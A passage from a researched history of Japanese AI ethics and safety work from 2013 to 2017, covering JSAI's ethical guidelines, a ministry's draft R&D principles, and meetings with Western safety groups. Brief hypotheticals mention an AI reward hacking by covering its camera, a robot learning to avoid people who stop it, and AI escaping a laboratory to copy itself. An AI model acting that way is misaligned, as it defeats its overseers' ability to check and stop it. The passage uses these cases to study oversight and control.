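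Takahashi also argued that a machine with a small lead over its rivals would not quickly come to dominate them. To outwit a rival, a machine has to predict what the rival will do, and the computation required often grows exponentially with the number of steps predicted. If each further step takes ten times as much computation, a machine with ten times its rival's computing power can predict only one step further, and six extra steps require a million times the power. Takahashi allowed for exceptions, since a machine that got ahead by luck might use the time before its rivals caught up to make its lead permanent.

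This is reassuring about one AI dominating others of similar ability, but people would be among the slowest competitors and could still have little influence even if the machines kept one another in check. Takahashi also thought that autonomous agents would generally tend to acquire resources, because resources help them predict their surroundings. He wrote that whether the world ends up with a singleton or several rival powers may depend on whether designers can limit this tendency. His argument is close to Omohundro's point about the chess program, but applied to a society of machines.

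### What the authors had read

Japanese researchers knew of the main English-language safety organisations by the end of 2013 and had discussed their central arguments in print by 2015.

| Text | Safety writers and bodies it mentions | What it uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Yamakawa's slides, December 2013 | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute | A list of organisations |
| Ichisugi, May 2014 | None | |
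| Arakawa and colleagues, May 2014 | Armstrong and Sotala; Sandberg and Bostrom | Forecasts |
| Matsuo, March 2015 | None | |
| Ema, 2015 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and their institutions | A guide to the field |
| Dentsu-ho's interview with Yamakawa, August 2015 | Omohundro, Bostrom | Why AI could be dangerous |
| Matsuo and colleagues, September 2016 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Amodei, Orseau | A survey of the risks |
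| Takahashi, June 2018 | Bostrom | Two of the four scenarios |

The reference lists alone would be misleading. Ema knew the field well and describes *Superintelligence* in her text, but she leaves it out of her references, so anyone who checked only those would group her with Ichisugi and Matsuo. Yamakawa's text is an interview and has no reference list, but it is the only one of these texts that credits Omohundro with the argument about self-preservation.

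These researchers mention Bostrom's book more than any other. Ema described it within a year of its publication. Ichisugi's paper came out a couple of months before the book, so he could not have used it, though Omohundro's article had been available for six years. Yudkowsky had less influence on these texts. Ema credited him with the idea of Friendly AI, and Matsuo and colleagues named him as MIRI's founder, but neither discussed his arguments in detail.

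The people who knew this literature were well placed to pass it on. Yamakawa, like Matsuo, served as JSAI's chief editor, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Japanese Cabinet Office overview from 2016 or later, *国外の検討動向* ("Trends in Deliberation Overseas"), included MIRI and the institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Boston. The overview describes MIRI as an organisation that predicts the effects of AI beyond human ability and studies how to make such AI beneficial.

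## The ethics committee and the first guidelines, 2014 to 2017

JSAI's ethics committee began with an argument about a magazine cover, not with a fear of superintelligence. The committee already existed in 2015, when Ema told AI researchers that they would soon have to answer for unfinished technology. By the summer of 2017, both JSAI and a government ministry had written rules for AI research.

### The cover of January 2014

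To attract more readers, JSAI changed the title of its magazine from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* with the January 2014 issue and held an online competition for a new cover. Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) explained in *Announcement on name change and new cover design* that most people had no interest in JSAI but might be interested in AI. The society received about a hundred designs in four weeks. The winning design came first in the votes of the editors and the public, and second in the directors' vote.

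The picture showed a young woman with a broom in her hand and a thick cable in her back. Matsuo and Kurihara described the idea as a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent. They admitted having worried about whether the picture suited a learned society and what past presidents would think, but did not mention how women might see it.

Critics called the cover sexist because it equated women with housework. The argument started in December 2013, and JSAI had apologised by 10 January, according to *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014). In March the magazine ran a special feature on the dispute, which included *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* by Ikeda and Yamasak (2014), two scholars of visual representation. The following January, Hirotaka Osawa summarised the arguments and announced another redesign in *Announcement about the Renewal of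 the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015).

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a history based on official documents and three interviews, describes the ethics committee as a direct result of this dispute and credits Ema with persuading JSAI to set it up. Matsuo's official JSAI statement on the guidelines (2017) dates the committee to 2014 and describes its interest in AI and society, but does not mention the cover. One member, Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University, wrote in his author's note to JSAI's 2016 article on ethics that the public reaction to the cover had drawn him to the subject. He and Ema both helped start a study group called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility. From April 2015 Ema also had a public research grant, described in *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems*, to bring AI researchers together with social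 scientists.

The dispute therefore explains why JSAI acted in 2014, but little of what the committee went on to write. According to JSAI's slides of June 2016, the committee's mission was to clarify AI's good and bad effects on society and to get people discussing them.

The slides list nine members. Matsuo, who had been chief editor when the cover appeared, chaired the committee. Toyoaki Nishida and Koichi Hori were former presidents of the society, and Hideaki Takeda worked at the National Institute of Informatics. The others were Hattori, Ema, the science fiction novelist Satoshi Hase, the management consultant Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. None of the nine was a professional ethicist. Matsuo was the only one who had helped found the whole brain architecture study group.

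### The draft of June 2016

After its public discussion in 2015, the committee tried to define AI ethics. Matsuo recalled, in JSAI's report of a 2017 meeting, that the members could not reach a single conclusion and found it hard to agree even on what AI was. They decided to begin with researchers' ethics, which they could write about without defining AI.

They also wanted to act before others did. In slides from June 2016, they warned that during the AI boom people outside the field might at any moment issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought, and that such rules could easily become a tool for politics or marketing. By writing its own rules, JSAI could keep some influence over the debate. This was prudent, but it also gave JSAI a reason to want a code whether or not the code changed anyone's behaviour.

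The committee presented a draft of ten articles at the society's convention on 6 June 2016. JSAI intended everyone who researched or developed AI to swear to obey it. According to the preamble, AI is general and potentially autonomous, so it could affect humanity in areas its developers had not imagined, and the developers' work could harm society whether or not they meant it to. This passage is the closest the committee's rules came to the AGI researchers' worries about accidents.

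The philosopher Shun Tutiya commented on the draft at the same meeting. In his slides, published by JSAI, he argued that AI researchers should not talk about the ethics of AI yet, because they had not decided what responsibility they had to society and were only one part of a society that would contain AI. He thought they needed a code first, partly to declare that they were not a cult, and compared it to the Hippocratic oath.

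Tutiya sorted the articles into duties of any citizen (obeying the law, respecting privacy, being fair and not harming others) and duties of an AI professional (being honest about the technology, warning of danger and giving explanations to the public). He found overlaps and confusion in the second group, and asked for a "meta" clause requiring researchers to follow the code and make others follow it. He also advised the committee not to declare anything it could not do.

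### What changed by February 2017

JSAI published replies to the meeting's comments on 30 June 2016. The committee then took comments online and produced a new draft in December. According to Matsuo's English statement, this draft became the final text after the board approved it, but according to a Korean translation published by JSAI, the committee consulted ethicists and the magazine's editors again after December and made more changes. On 28 February 2017, JSAI announced the final text, now called "guidelines" instead of a "code". JSAI's English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), followed in May.

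The committee reduced ten articles to nine by merging three pairs and adding two new articles, one on safety and one addressed to AI. It also made several duties weaker:

| Subject | Draft, June 2016 | Guidelines, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | All AI researchers and developers, who swear to obey | JSAI members, who try to follow the guidelines |
| Threats to human safety | Researchers must eliminate them | Members try to eliminate them |
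| Keeping AI controllable | No article | Article 5 |
| Discrimination | Banned by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability | Members take care not to discriminate |
| Unintended harm to others | Researchers should repair or reduce the damage | No such duty |
| The public | Researchers educate people and correct their mistakes | Members also learn from the public |
| AI's own conduct | No article | Article 9 |

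The weaker wording fits Tutiya's advice, since no researcher can promise to eliminate every threat to human safety. But researchers could have fulfilled some of the deleted duties. Under the draft, for example, a researcher whose program accidentally wiped a hospital's records would have had a duty to help restore them.

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* criticises the final guidelines for not mentioning sexism or gender discrimination, although a dispute over sexism had led to the committee's creation. The draft had listed sex among the forbidden grounds for discrimination. The committee may have cut the whole list only to shorten the article, but the cut was odd given the committee's origin.

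The committee also removed the draft preamble's warning about unintended harm, and the final version mentions only misuse and abuse. This fits the view of most experts on the committee, who doubted that AI itself was a risk. In the same revision, though, the committee described the field's aim more ambitiously than before. According to JSAI's Japanese text, AI research aims at AI that has humanlike intelligence and learns and acts autonomously. This is close to a definition of AGI, although most JSAI members worked on narrow AI.

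The English version of JSAI's guidelines is stricter than the Japanese. In English, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", while in Japanese they only try to act on them. The English version also states that people who expose misuse will suffer no loss, while under the Japanese version members should try to prevent such losses.

### The articles on safety

Article 5 was the committee's main addition on safety. Under it, members recognise their responsibility for the safety and control of AI. When they develop or use AI, they keep safety, controllability and any necessary confidentiality in mind, and they try to inform and warn its users. The article does not define control or set a test for it, so a programmer who considers giving a robot an off switch but decides it costs too much may comply, as does one who installs a reliable switch.

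Article 7 is firmer. Members have to check the results of the AI they develop and "must" warn society about potential dangers. The draft also used "must" here, but most of its other uses of the word were dropped from the final version. If a member found that her warehouse robot had learned to avoid the people who stop it, Article 7 would require her to warn the public, even if the company that paid for the robot wanted her to stay silent.

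Neither article had any means of enforcement. Matsuo wrote that JSAI had no immediate plans to check papers or projects against the guidelines, but would consider a practical process if most members and the public wanted one. He described the guidelines as a way to start a conversation and as a statement of the obvious fact that the society does research for the public's benefit. He also quoted Tutiya's remark that the public should know that researchers "are not mad scientists". *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* objects that this treats legitimate concerns as a misunderstanding.

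### Article 9

The ninth article, which had no counterpart in the draft, is the best known. In JSAI's English version, AI "must abide by the policies described above in the same manner as the members" to become a member or quasi-member of society, meaning human society rather than JSAI.

This can be read as a rule for machines. Matsuo compared it to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. At the public discussion in May 2017, he said that high-level AI did not exist yet but should follow the guidelines once researchers had created it.

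Read literally, however, the rule would require an AI to constantly make itself more capable, because under Article 8 JSAI's members constantly work to improve their own abilities. This is harmless advice for a professor, but Bostrom and others feared a machine that did the same. The committee evidently did not write the first eight articles with a machine in mind.

Article 9 makes more sense as a duty on developers. In the Japanese text, an AI that is to become a member of society must *be able* to follow the guidelines, and only the people who build it can give it that ability. Matsuo called the guidelines "reflexive", meaning that they also apply to what people make under them. On this reading, the article is a short statement of value alignment, though it does not use the term or offer a method. But all the earlier articles begin with JSAI's members and this one still does not mention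 them, so no particular person has failed in a duty if an AI breaks the rules.

The condition about joining society leaves another gap, because Article 9 does not apply to a system that nobody wants to admit, such as a trading program or a weapon, and such a system could still do a great deal of damage. In their 2016 article, the committee's members had discussed whether an AI might one day have a legal status like a company's, as an "artificial person". They imagined such persons competing on safety as companies compete for profit. Article 9 would be a reasonable requirement for that status.

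Matsuo gave a third explanation, that the committee wrote the article to provoke discussion. He wanted people to ask what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for an AI to comply. He noted that people in the European Union were already debating legal personhood for robots. The article did provoke discussion, and scholars were still discussing it years later. But articles in a code of conduct are rarely written for that purpose, and this one may have drawn attention away from Article 7, which members could follow immediately.

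*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* reads the article as a sign that its authors saw the line between people and AI, as ethical subjects, as porous and likely to disappear. AI researchers often present this attitude as a cultural difference between Japan and the West, though other scholars dispute this. The history also argues that people in Japan often use science fiction to interest the public in AI while emphasising its benefits over its risks. Matsuo wrote that in the country of *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, many people could easily imagine AI as a member of society.

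Article 9 has both Japanese and American influences, although it looks like the most Japanese part of the guidelines. Osamu Tezuka, the creator of *Astro Boy*, wrote its robot laws under the influence of Asimov, an American. The committee already had an interest in Asimov. In June 2016, its members feared that outsiders would issue "three laws of AI". In September, they wrote that they had long wanted a simple set of such laws themselves, but that the subject was too complicated for one.

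### From the ministry to the G7

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications, separately started a study group in February 2015 on how more intelligent information technology would change society. The group reported on 30 June. A second group, formed in February 2016, considered what would happen once AI systems were connected to one another. In an interim report of 15 April, it proposed a "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with AI networks and share knowledge freely and safely.

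Two weeks later, on 29 and 30 April, the G7 information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu. Japan, as host, introduced principles for AI development. The ministers discussed them and agreed to continue leading the international discussion, with the help of organisations such as the OECD. Putting AI development on the agenda was a diplomatic success for Japan, but the meeting did not commit any country to the principles.

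The ministry then set up a larger advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, on 31 October 2016. On 28 July 2017 the ministry published the Conference's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017). The draft has nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability.

Its definition of AI covers software that can change its own outputs or programs while in use, by learning or by other methods. According to a footnote, this mainly means narrow AI but could also include AGI if it had the same ability. The drafters had therefore considered AGI and decided not to write separate rules for it.

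### Controllability and safety in the 2017 draft

The principle of controllability is a single sentence: "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." The attached comments add that developers should try to assess the risks in advance through verification, which confirms that a system is formally consistent, and validation, which confirms that it does what it is meant to do. For a cleaning robot, verification could show that the program always follows its rule about where to clean, while validation would show whether the house ends up clean.

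The difference matters because of "reward hacking", one of the accidents described in Amodei and his colleagues' paper, which the drafters cite. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt could cover the camera. It would then pass a check of its formal goal but leave the house dirty. The drafters also listed the risk that a system would start to work in unintended ways as it learns during use.

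The guidelines suggested testing a system in a laboratory or a sandbox, a closed computing environment, before anyone uses it in society. Developers should then consider whether supervision (monitoring and warnings) and countermeasures (shutting the system down, disconnecting it or repairing it) would work. Either people or "other trustworthy AI systems" could carry these out. Using AI systems is attractive when the supervised system acts too fast for a person to follow, but somebody then has to establish that the supervising AI is also trustworthy.

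The principle of safety covers only harm to people's lives, bodies or property "through actuators or other devices" (actuators are the parts that make a machine move). The drafters distinguished intrinsic safety, such as limiting the kinetic energy of a robot's arm, from functional safety, such as adding automatic braking. They also wanted developers to explain their intentions if a machine would have to make judgements about safety, such as whom to protect first in an accident.

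This principle would hardly cover an AI that persuades people to harm themselves, or one that escapes over the internet and copies itself. The drafters put such problems under controllability, security or ethics, if they covered them at all. The guidelines also exempt development in a closed space with sufficient security, which the drafters justified by citing academic freedom and the smaller effect on society. The exemption is reasonable as long as the system stays in the closed space, but if a system might try to get out, its developers would most need the rules while it is still in the laboratory.

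### Concessions to industry

Seven of the 37 members of the committee that drafted the principles came from large technology companies: NEC, Fujitsu, NTT Data, Hitachi, IBM, Microsoft and Google. The published draft does not record their arguments, but its assurances suggest what companies objected to.

The drafters wrote, with "NOT" in capitals, that it was not appropriate to treat the principles as a step towards regulation while the technology was still developing. They called the guidelines "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", and promised not to burden developers excessively or hinder research that used a particular technique. In a footnote to the principle of transparency, they wrote that developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or learning data, and that any interpretation must take trade secrets into account.

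Some of these objections are good. A rule written in 2017 for one kind of neural network would soon have been out of date, and publishing a system's source code can make it easier to attack. But together the concessions leave very little that a company could violate. It can keep its code secret, work without restriction in a secure laboratory, and afterwards pay attention to controllability "to the extent possible".

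Industry was one reason for the soft wording, and disagreement among the drafters was another. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* cites a person who helped draft the principles, who said that some computer scientists in the group argued that people would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said they must. The group chose abstract language that both sides could accept. Developers could agree to "pay attention to controllability" even if they believed control was impossible. The computer scientists' argument, a blunt statement of the control problem, had reached a government committee by 2017, but readers could not tell this from the published principles.

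### Where the rules came from

Most of JSAI's guidelines come from research ethics. Nearly all of the first eight articles would suit a society of chemists if the word "AI" were replaced. At the May 2017 discussion, Ema divided AI ethics into the ethics of researchers, the ethics of developing AI and dealing with its effects, and AI that itself behaves ethically, and she put the guidelines mostly in the first group.

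The ministry took its principle of safety from product safety. Ichisugi had borrowed the same idea from machinery design in 2014, including the example of kinetic energy. He is not on the ministry's lists, and the idea was standard among engineers, so the resemblance probably comes from a common source rather than his influence.

Both groups drew on work from abroad about control. The ministry's drafters cite the Future of Life Institute's 2015 paper on research priorities alongside Amodei's. Matsuo and colleagues had discussed both papers in a September 2016 article, which summarised the institute's priorities as verification, validity, security and control. Article 5, which refers to controllability, appeared only after that discussion was published. The timing is consistent with the committee borrowing the idea from these papers, but it could also have taken it from the ministry, which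 several of its members advised. Another interviewee said the ministry's group combined principles from two American organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the engineers' association IEEE. The institute's Asilomar principles came out only a month before JSAI's guidelines, too late to have had much effect on the December draft.

The AGI researchers Matsuo, Yamakawa, Takahashi and Satoshi Kurihara all sat on the ministry's drafting committee, but they had little visible influence on the text. Apart from the footnote on AGI, the passage closest to their interests is a warning, under the principle of collaboration, that connected AI systems could produce unintended events. Takahashi made a similar point the next year in his ecosystem scenario, but the ministry had been studying networks of AI before the committee existed, so he may have learned as much from the ministry as it did from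 him. Neither document includes Yamakawa's two top-level goals for every advanced AI or Ichisugi's proposal to regulate the possession of highly intelligent robots.

### The rules after 2017

In 2019 the ministry followed its 2017 draft with guidelines on using AI. In March of that year, a Cabinet Office council published *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which largely combined the ministry's two sets of guidelines but dropped the idea behind Article 9. The 2017 draft was never binding, so its influence on developers now depends on the documents that absorbed it.

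JSAI's ethics committee got a new chair in 2018 and, according to JSAI, created an award in 2019 for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI. As of 2026, JSAI's website still has the February 2017 text of the guidelines, with Matsuo's explanation that the society has no immediate plans to enforce them.

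## Meetings with the English-speaking safety field in 2017

Before 2017, Japanese AGI researchers had mostly learned about AI safety by reading, though Yamakawa had attended the Oxford conference where Bostrom spoke. In 2017 they met many of the people whose work they had read, first in California and then in Japan.

### Matsuo at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, from 5 to 8 January. Matsuo attended but is not listed as a speaker on the programme. He seems to have been the only person from a Japanese institution among those Conn (2017) names in the group photograph in *Beneficial AI 2017*. The other guests included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Amodei, Orseau, LeCun, Bengio and Ng, all of whom JSAI's ethics committee had mentioned in its article four months earlier. Matsuo also had a chance to meet Omohundro, whose argument he had left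 unanswered in his 2015 slides.

The conference led to 23 principles, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Several of them deal with matters that Japanese researchers had already raised:

- Under principle 5, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.
- Under principle 10, designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous AI match human values. Article 9 of JSAI's guidelines, published the next month, is addressed to AI itself, so the Asilomar version is clearer about who has to do the work.
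- Under principle 16, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. Yamakawa had said much the same in 2015, when he wanted society to agree before anyone handed over court rulings or driving.
- Under principle 22, AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself needs strict controls. Ichisugi had named self-modification and copying as causes of serious danger in 2014.

These similarities do not show that either influenced the other. Attendees did not have to sign the principles, so Matsuo's presence does not show what he thought of them.

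### The spring meetings in Japan

On 6 March, Matsuo gave the opening keynote at a conference on AI for social good at Waseda University in Tokyo, according to the agenda for Digital Asia Hub's *AI in Asia* (2017). On 14 and 15 March, the communications ministry held an international forum on its draft guidelines, with about 200 participants. Jaan Tallinn spoke for the Future of Life Institute. In an interview that April, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa recalled suggesting a "kill switch" in the network as one way to limit the autonomy of cloud-based AI. Such a switch would stop a program that depends on the network but do little against one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

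The engineers' association IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document on AI ethics by more than 150 people, in December 2016. Ema and Nagakura organised a workshop on it in Japan. The participants' comments appeared on 22 May in the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) ("Comments from Participants"). IEEE planned to develop the document into technical standards, which would give engineers something more definite to follow than JSAI's guidelines.

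Two days later JSAI held its public discussion of the guidelines at its convention in Nagoya. John Havens of IEEE and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute sent video messages, and Danit Gal, who chaired an IEEE outreach committee, joined Matsuo, Yamakawa and others on the panel. According to JSAI's summary, Gal liked the idea that researchers should learn from the public as well as inform it. She was more doubtful about Article 9, saying that people do not fully understand human intelligence, yet they build AI in their own image and expect it to be as accountable as humans.

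Gal also asked whether an AI that could join society should have rights as well as duties, including freedom of expression and "unsupervised autonomy". The panellists answered that an AI partner would deserve freedom of expression, but they do not seem to have addressed unsupervised autonomy. That question matters more for safety, because a machine with a right to act without supervision would be hard to stop.

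The discussion came closest to the dangers of AGI when Makoto Shiono asked about autonomous weapons. Gal said that such weapons already existed, and asked the panel whether engineers should build one even if they could. Some panellists replied that generality means autonomy, so researchers would have to find technical ways to deal with its dangers. This is plausible for AGI, since a machine that handles unforeseen tasks must make some decisions by itself. But autonomy does not require generality, since even a landmine can explode without a human command. The meeting ended with an agreement that JSAI would work with IEEE and the Future of Life Institute.

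### The October events

The largest meetings took place in Tokyo. Ryota Kanai, head of the AI start-up Araya, helped to organise them and reported to the ministry afterwards. In *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告* ("Report on AI and Society and Beneficial AI Tokyo"), he explained that foreign groups were agreeing on guidelines for AI at gatherings such as Asilomar, and that people in Japan needed to link their activities to that community. He thus wanted ideas to spread, and expected them to do so in both directions.

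"AI and Society", on 10 and 11 October, drew 560 people to Toranomon Hills, where *WIRED* had held its singularity summit two years earlier. The programme covered current AI, future technology and the effects of AI on society. In a session on the long term, Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, surveyed research problems in AI safety, and Francesca Rossi of IBM talked about value alignment. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the University of Tokyo argued that AI would inevitably cause unemployment and that people would need AI to solve the problem. In the panel afterwards, the speakers discussed whether safety work on existing systems would still be useful for more advanced ones. Krakovna (2017) concluded in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* that general insights were more likely to carry over than details.

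Krakovna found Japanese researchers more open than Western ones to discussing human-level AI and consciousness. She thought most were more interested in near-term ethics but curious about long-term problems. She formed this impression in a week, and people who attend a symposium on AI and society are probably more open to such subjects than their colleagues. Her impression fits JSAI's willingness to include AGI in its magazine and conventions while most members worked on other things.

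"Beneficial AI Tokyo", a smaller meeting on 12 October, was more like the Asilomar conference. CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk, helped to organise it, and its report *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) presents the meeting as a successor to the Future of Life Institute's conferences in Puerto Rico and California. CSER counted around 100 participants, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries, while Kanai counted 90. Three of the ten organising committee members worked in Japan: Kanai, his colleague Ayako Fukui, and Ema.

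In the morning, Ema chaired a panel of academic and non-profit groups on which Hideaki Takeda represented JSAI, and Tallinn chaired a panel of companies on which Matsuo represented the Japan Deep Learning Association. In the afternoon, participants split up to discuss thirteen topics. According to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, these included technical safety, an AI arms race, the next steps for a beneficial AI community in Japan, and what AI could do for the world's poorest billion people. They met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing who said what, so it is impossible to tell which ideas came from the Japanese participants.

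### The Tokyo Statement

The participants endorsed a joint statement, "Cooperation for Beneficial AI", and the organisers invited others to sign it on a page titled *The Tokyo Statement*. Signatories urge developers to meet the challenges of AI "in a spirit of cooperation, not competition". They want AI to be demonstrably safe, reliable and robust, and they want every culture and nation to have a voice in how people develop and use it.

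The aim in the Tokyo statement was to align AI with the values of the communities where people would use it, rather than with human values in general, as in the Asilomar principles. The Tokyo approach suits a care robot, which might reasonably behave differently in Osaka and Oslo. It works less well for a system whose effects cross borders, because designers cannot satisfy two communities that want opposite things from the same system. The signatories themselves expected the impact of AI to be global wherever people developed it.

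The statement was easy to sign because it contained no references to AGI, superintelligence or human extinction, and no specific commitments.

### The workshop on an AI race

On 13 October, fourteen people met at Araya's office to discuss how to avoid the worst effects of a race to build powerful AI. Five of them worked in Japan: Yamakawa, Ema, Kanai and two of Kanai's colleagues. The company GoodAI organised the workshop with its AI Roadmap Institute. They had held the first one in Prague on 29 May, for which GoodAI (2017) lists no participants from Japan. GoodAI was preparing a public contest for solutions, due to start in January 2018. It published its findings in December in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* (Rosa, 2017).

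Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote the full report, feared that developers in a race might neglect safety or break agreements, and that a few winners might keep the benefits. In one exercise, participants considered what the main stakeholders wanted, how they could get it and what might persuade them to cooperate. The group also paired assumptions about the race with counter-assumptions. For example, they paired the assumption that AGI may need a large, well-funded project with the counter-assumption that a small group may find the few insights that matter. WBAI's volunteers could finish first only if the counter-assumption was true.

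The group described three directions for AI:

- In the first, one developer builds an AGI that quickly transforms society and leaves everyone else years behind.
- In the second, AGI is a "Swiss Army knife", a collection of expert components that different organisations might control, so power would be more evenly spread.
- In the third, companies compete to build better narrow AI without getting closer to AGI.

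The second resembles WBAI's plan to join separate modules, except that WBAI wanted everyone to have all of them. Yamakawa might also have objected that a collection of narrow programs could be a "big switch", which passes tests without being general.

Rosa and colleagues thought that developers in 2017 were competing for talent and better narrow AI, and that a winner-takes-all race might start in about fifteen years. They preferred to manage the race rather than avoid it, because competition can also produce good solutions. They wanted coming second to be acceptable, and they wanted competitors to trust one another.

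An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Two laboratories are racing, and each can test its system or skip the tests. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, its chance rises to 80 per cent. An untested winner causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time, which leaves both with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1, and coming second is worth nothing. The first laboratory's expected results are:

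| First laboratory | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Skips | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Skipping is better whatever the rival does, so both skip and get 0.45, although both would have got 0.50 by testing. Now suppose that the winner shares the benefits and second place is worth 0.8:

| First laboratory | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Skips | 0.88 | 0.81 |

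Sharing has made testing the better choice for each laboratory, but only if its rival also tests. Cooperation is now possible, though it still requires the laboratories to trust each other.

Participants in the workshop came up with questions and proposals for the contest but tested none of them. Rosa and colleagues also thought that people were a greater danger than AI at the time, and that scaremongering in the media could lead to excessive regulation. Developers stand to gain from that view, though Ema and the Cambridge researchers were not developers.

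### The interview with Yamakawa

Members of the Future of Life Institute interviewed Yamakawa on 5 April 2017, before the October meetings. They published the full transcript on 12 October, the day of Beneficial AI Tokyo, and a much shorter version on 23 October.

Yamakawa gave WBAI's target of 2030 for AGI, an average of estimates by people involved in the initiative. He had given an earlier date, 2023, when Bostrom and others surveyed experts in about 2011 or 2012. Kurzweil expected AI to match one person in 2029 and all of humanity in 2045, but Yamakawa thought getting from the first level to the second might take only days or months, because the first AGI could create large numbers of AI researchers that worked around the clock.

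Assuming a population of ten billion, Kurzweil's forecast amounts to about 33 doublings in sixteen years, or one every six months. The same growth in four months would require a doubling every three or four days. Nobody can build computers that fast, so most of the gain would have to come from better programs. Yamakawa acknowledged that an electricity shortage might slow the growth. His other evidence, from shogi, suggests a slower pace, since programs took a few years to go from the level of top players to well beyond it.

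The website of Yamakawa's laboratory used Easter Island to illustrate existential risk. When asked about this risk, Yamakawa said that it grew with the number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity. He compared people with bamboo spears in a large field, who are unlikely to wipe each other out, to people with bombs in a small room, who could. He said that people might be able to watch and trust one another in a group of ten, but not in a group of ten billion. He suggested calculating humanity's "half-life" from the number of such decision-makers, though he doubted how useful the result would be.

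Suppose ten million people could each destroy humanity, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year. The risk is then about 1 per cent a year, and humanity has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. With a hundred million such people, that period falls to seven years.

This model is an argument against his own plan for open development, because giving everyone an AGI that can help make weapons increases the number of people who could destroy humanity. He expected the United Nations, governments and companies to control advanced AI together, using some AI systems to monitor others, which might reconcile openness with safety. He did not explain how these institutions would control software that anyone could download, and he admitted that there was still no good strategy for complete safety.

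On safe design, he argued that an AI modelled on the brain would more easily have human behaviour and values, which he equated with what the institute called value alignment. An AI that looks after children, for example, has to understand how a child feels. But an AI could understand feelings without caring about them, as a swindler does. He thought it was not at all too early to work on safety, and warned of "normalcy bias", the tendency to assume that things will stay all right because they have been so far.

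He proposed a basic income of 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month to share the benefits. He said little about races between developers, though he remarked that people tend to put their own country before humanity. He hoped that Japan would become a trusted adviser on managing AI, and that any genius who completed AGI overnight would consult Japan.

Much of this was already in his earlier work. He wrote his vision of the future in July 2015, combining the two goals he gave Dentsu-ho that summer, everyone's happiness and humanity's survival. In it, people and public AI systems would form an ecosystem too complex for anyone to understand, and people would control only its basic direction. In the full transcript, this happens "under the purview of a superintelligence". The shorter version has "support" instead of "purview", which makes the superintelligence sound much less like a ruler.

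He went further than he had in 2015, suggesting as a personal view that people might come to value the survival of intelligence more than that of the human race. Existential risk would then fall dramatically, he suggested, since AI or even evolved microbes could carry intelligence into space. The risk would fall because human extinction alone would no longer count as an existential disaster, not because people would be safer. His view has some common ground with Oxford's, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

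Yamakawa also said that he had independently realised the importance of "creative intelligence" in the late 1990s, and had learned only in the late 2000s that others had thought of it long before. He now equated the term with AI that improves itself. He was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and the idea concerns how AI might advance rather than how it might go wrong.

Few AGI developers discussed safety at such length. Seth Baum's survey of AGI projects, published in November 2017, identified 45 projects (an updated survey in 2020 counted 72) and found that most were not active on safety. By then, WBAI's chair had at least given this interview and joined the race workshop, though these were discussions of safety rather than research on it.

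### English terms and Japanese words

Yamakawa told his interviewers that translating "existential risk" directly as "survival risk" might confuse Japanese readers because the words have different nuances. In an overview from about this time, the Cabinet Office used the ordinary word *kiki*, "crisis", for the dangers that the institutes in Boston and Oxford studied.

| English term | Japanese wording by 2017 | How people used it |
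|---|---|---|
| Control problem | *Seigyo kanosei* ("controllability") | In JSAI's guidelines and the ministry's draft, as something developers should keep in mind |
| Value alignment | No set term found | JSAI expressed a similar idea in Article 9 |
| Race | No special term found | Speakers mostly worried that Japan would lose |
| Existential risk | *Kiki* ("crisis") | In the Cabinet Office's overview, for dangers from technology |

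The Japanese words are broader than the English ones. "Controllability" can also describe a factory robot, and "crisis" a bank failure, so a Japanese reader could see these words without learning that they referred to a particular argument about machines more capable than people. The Japanese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in November 2017, too late to help with any of that year's meetings.

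### The participants since 2017

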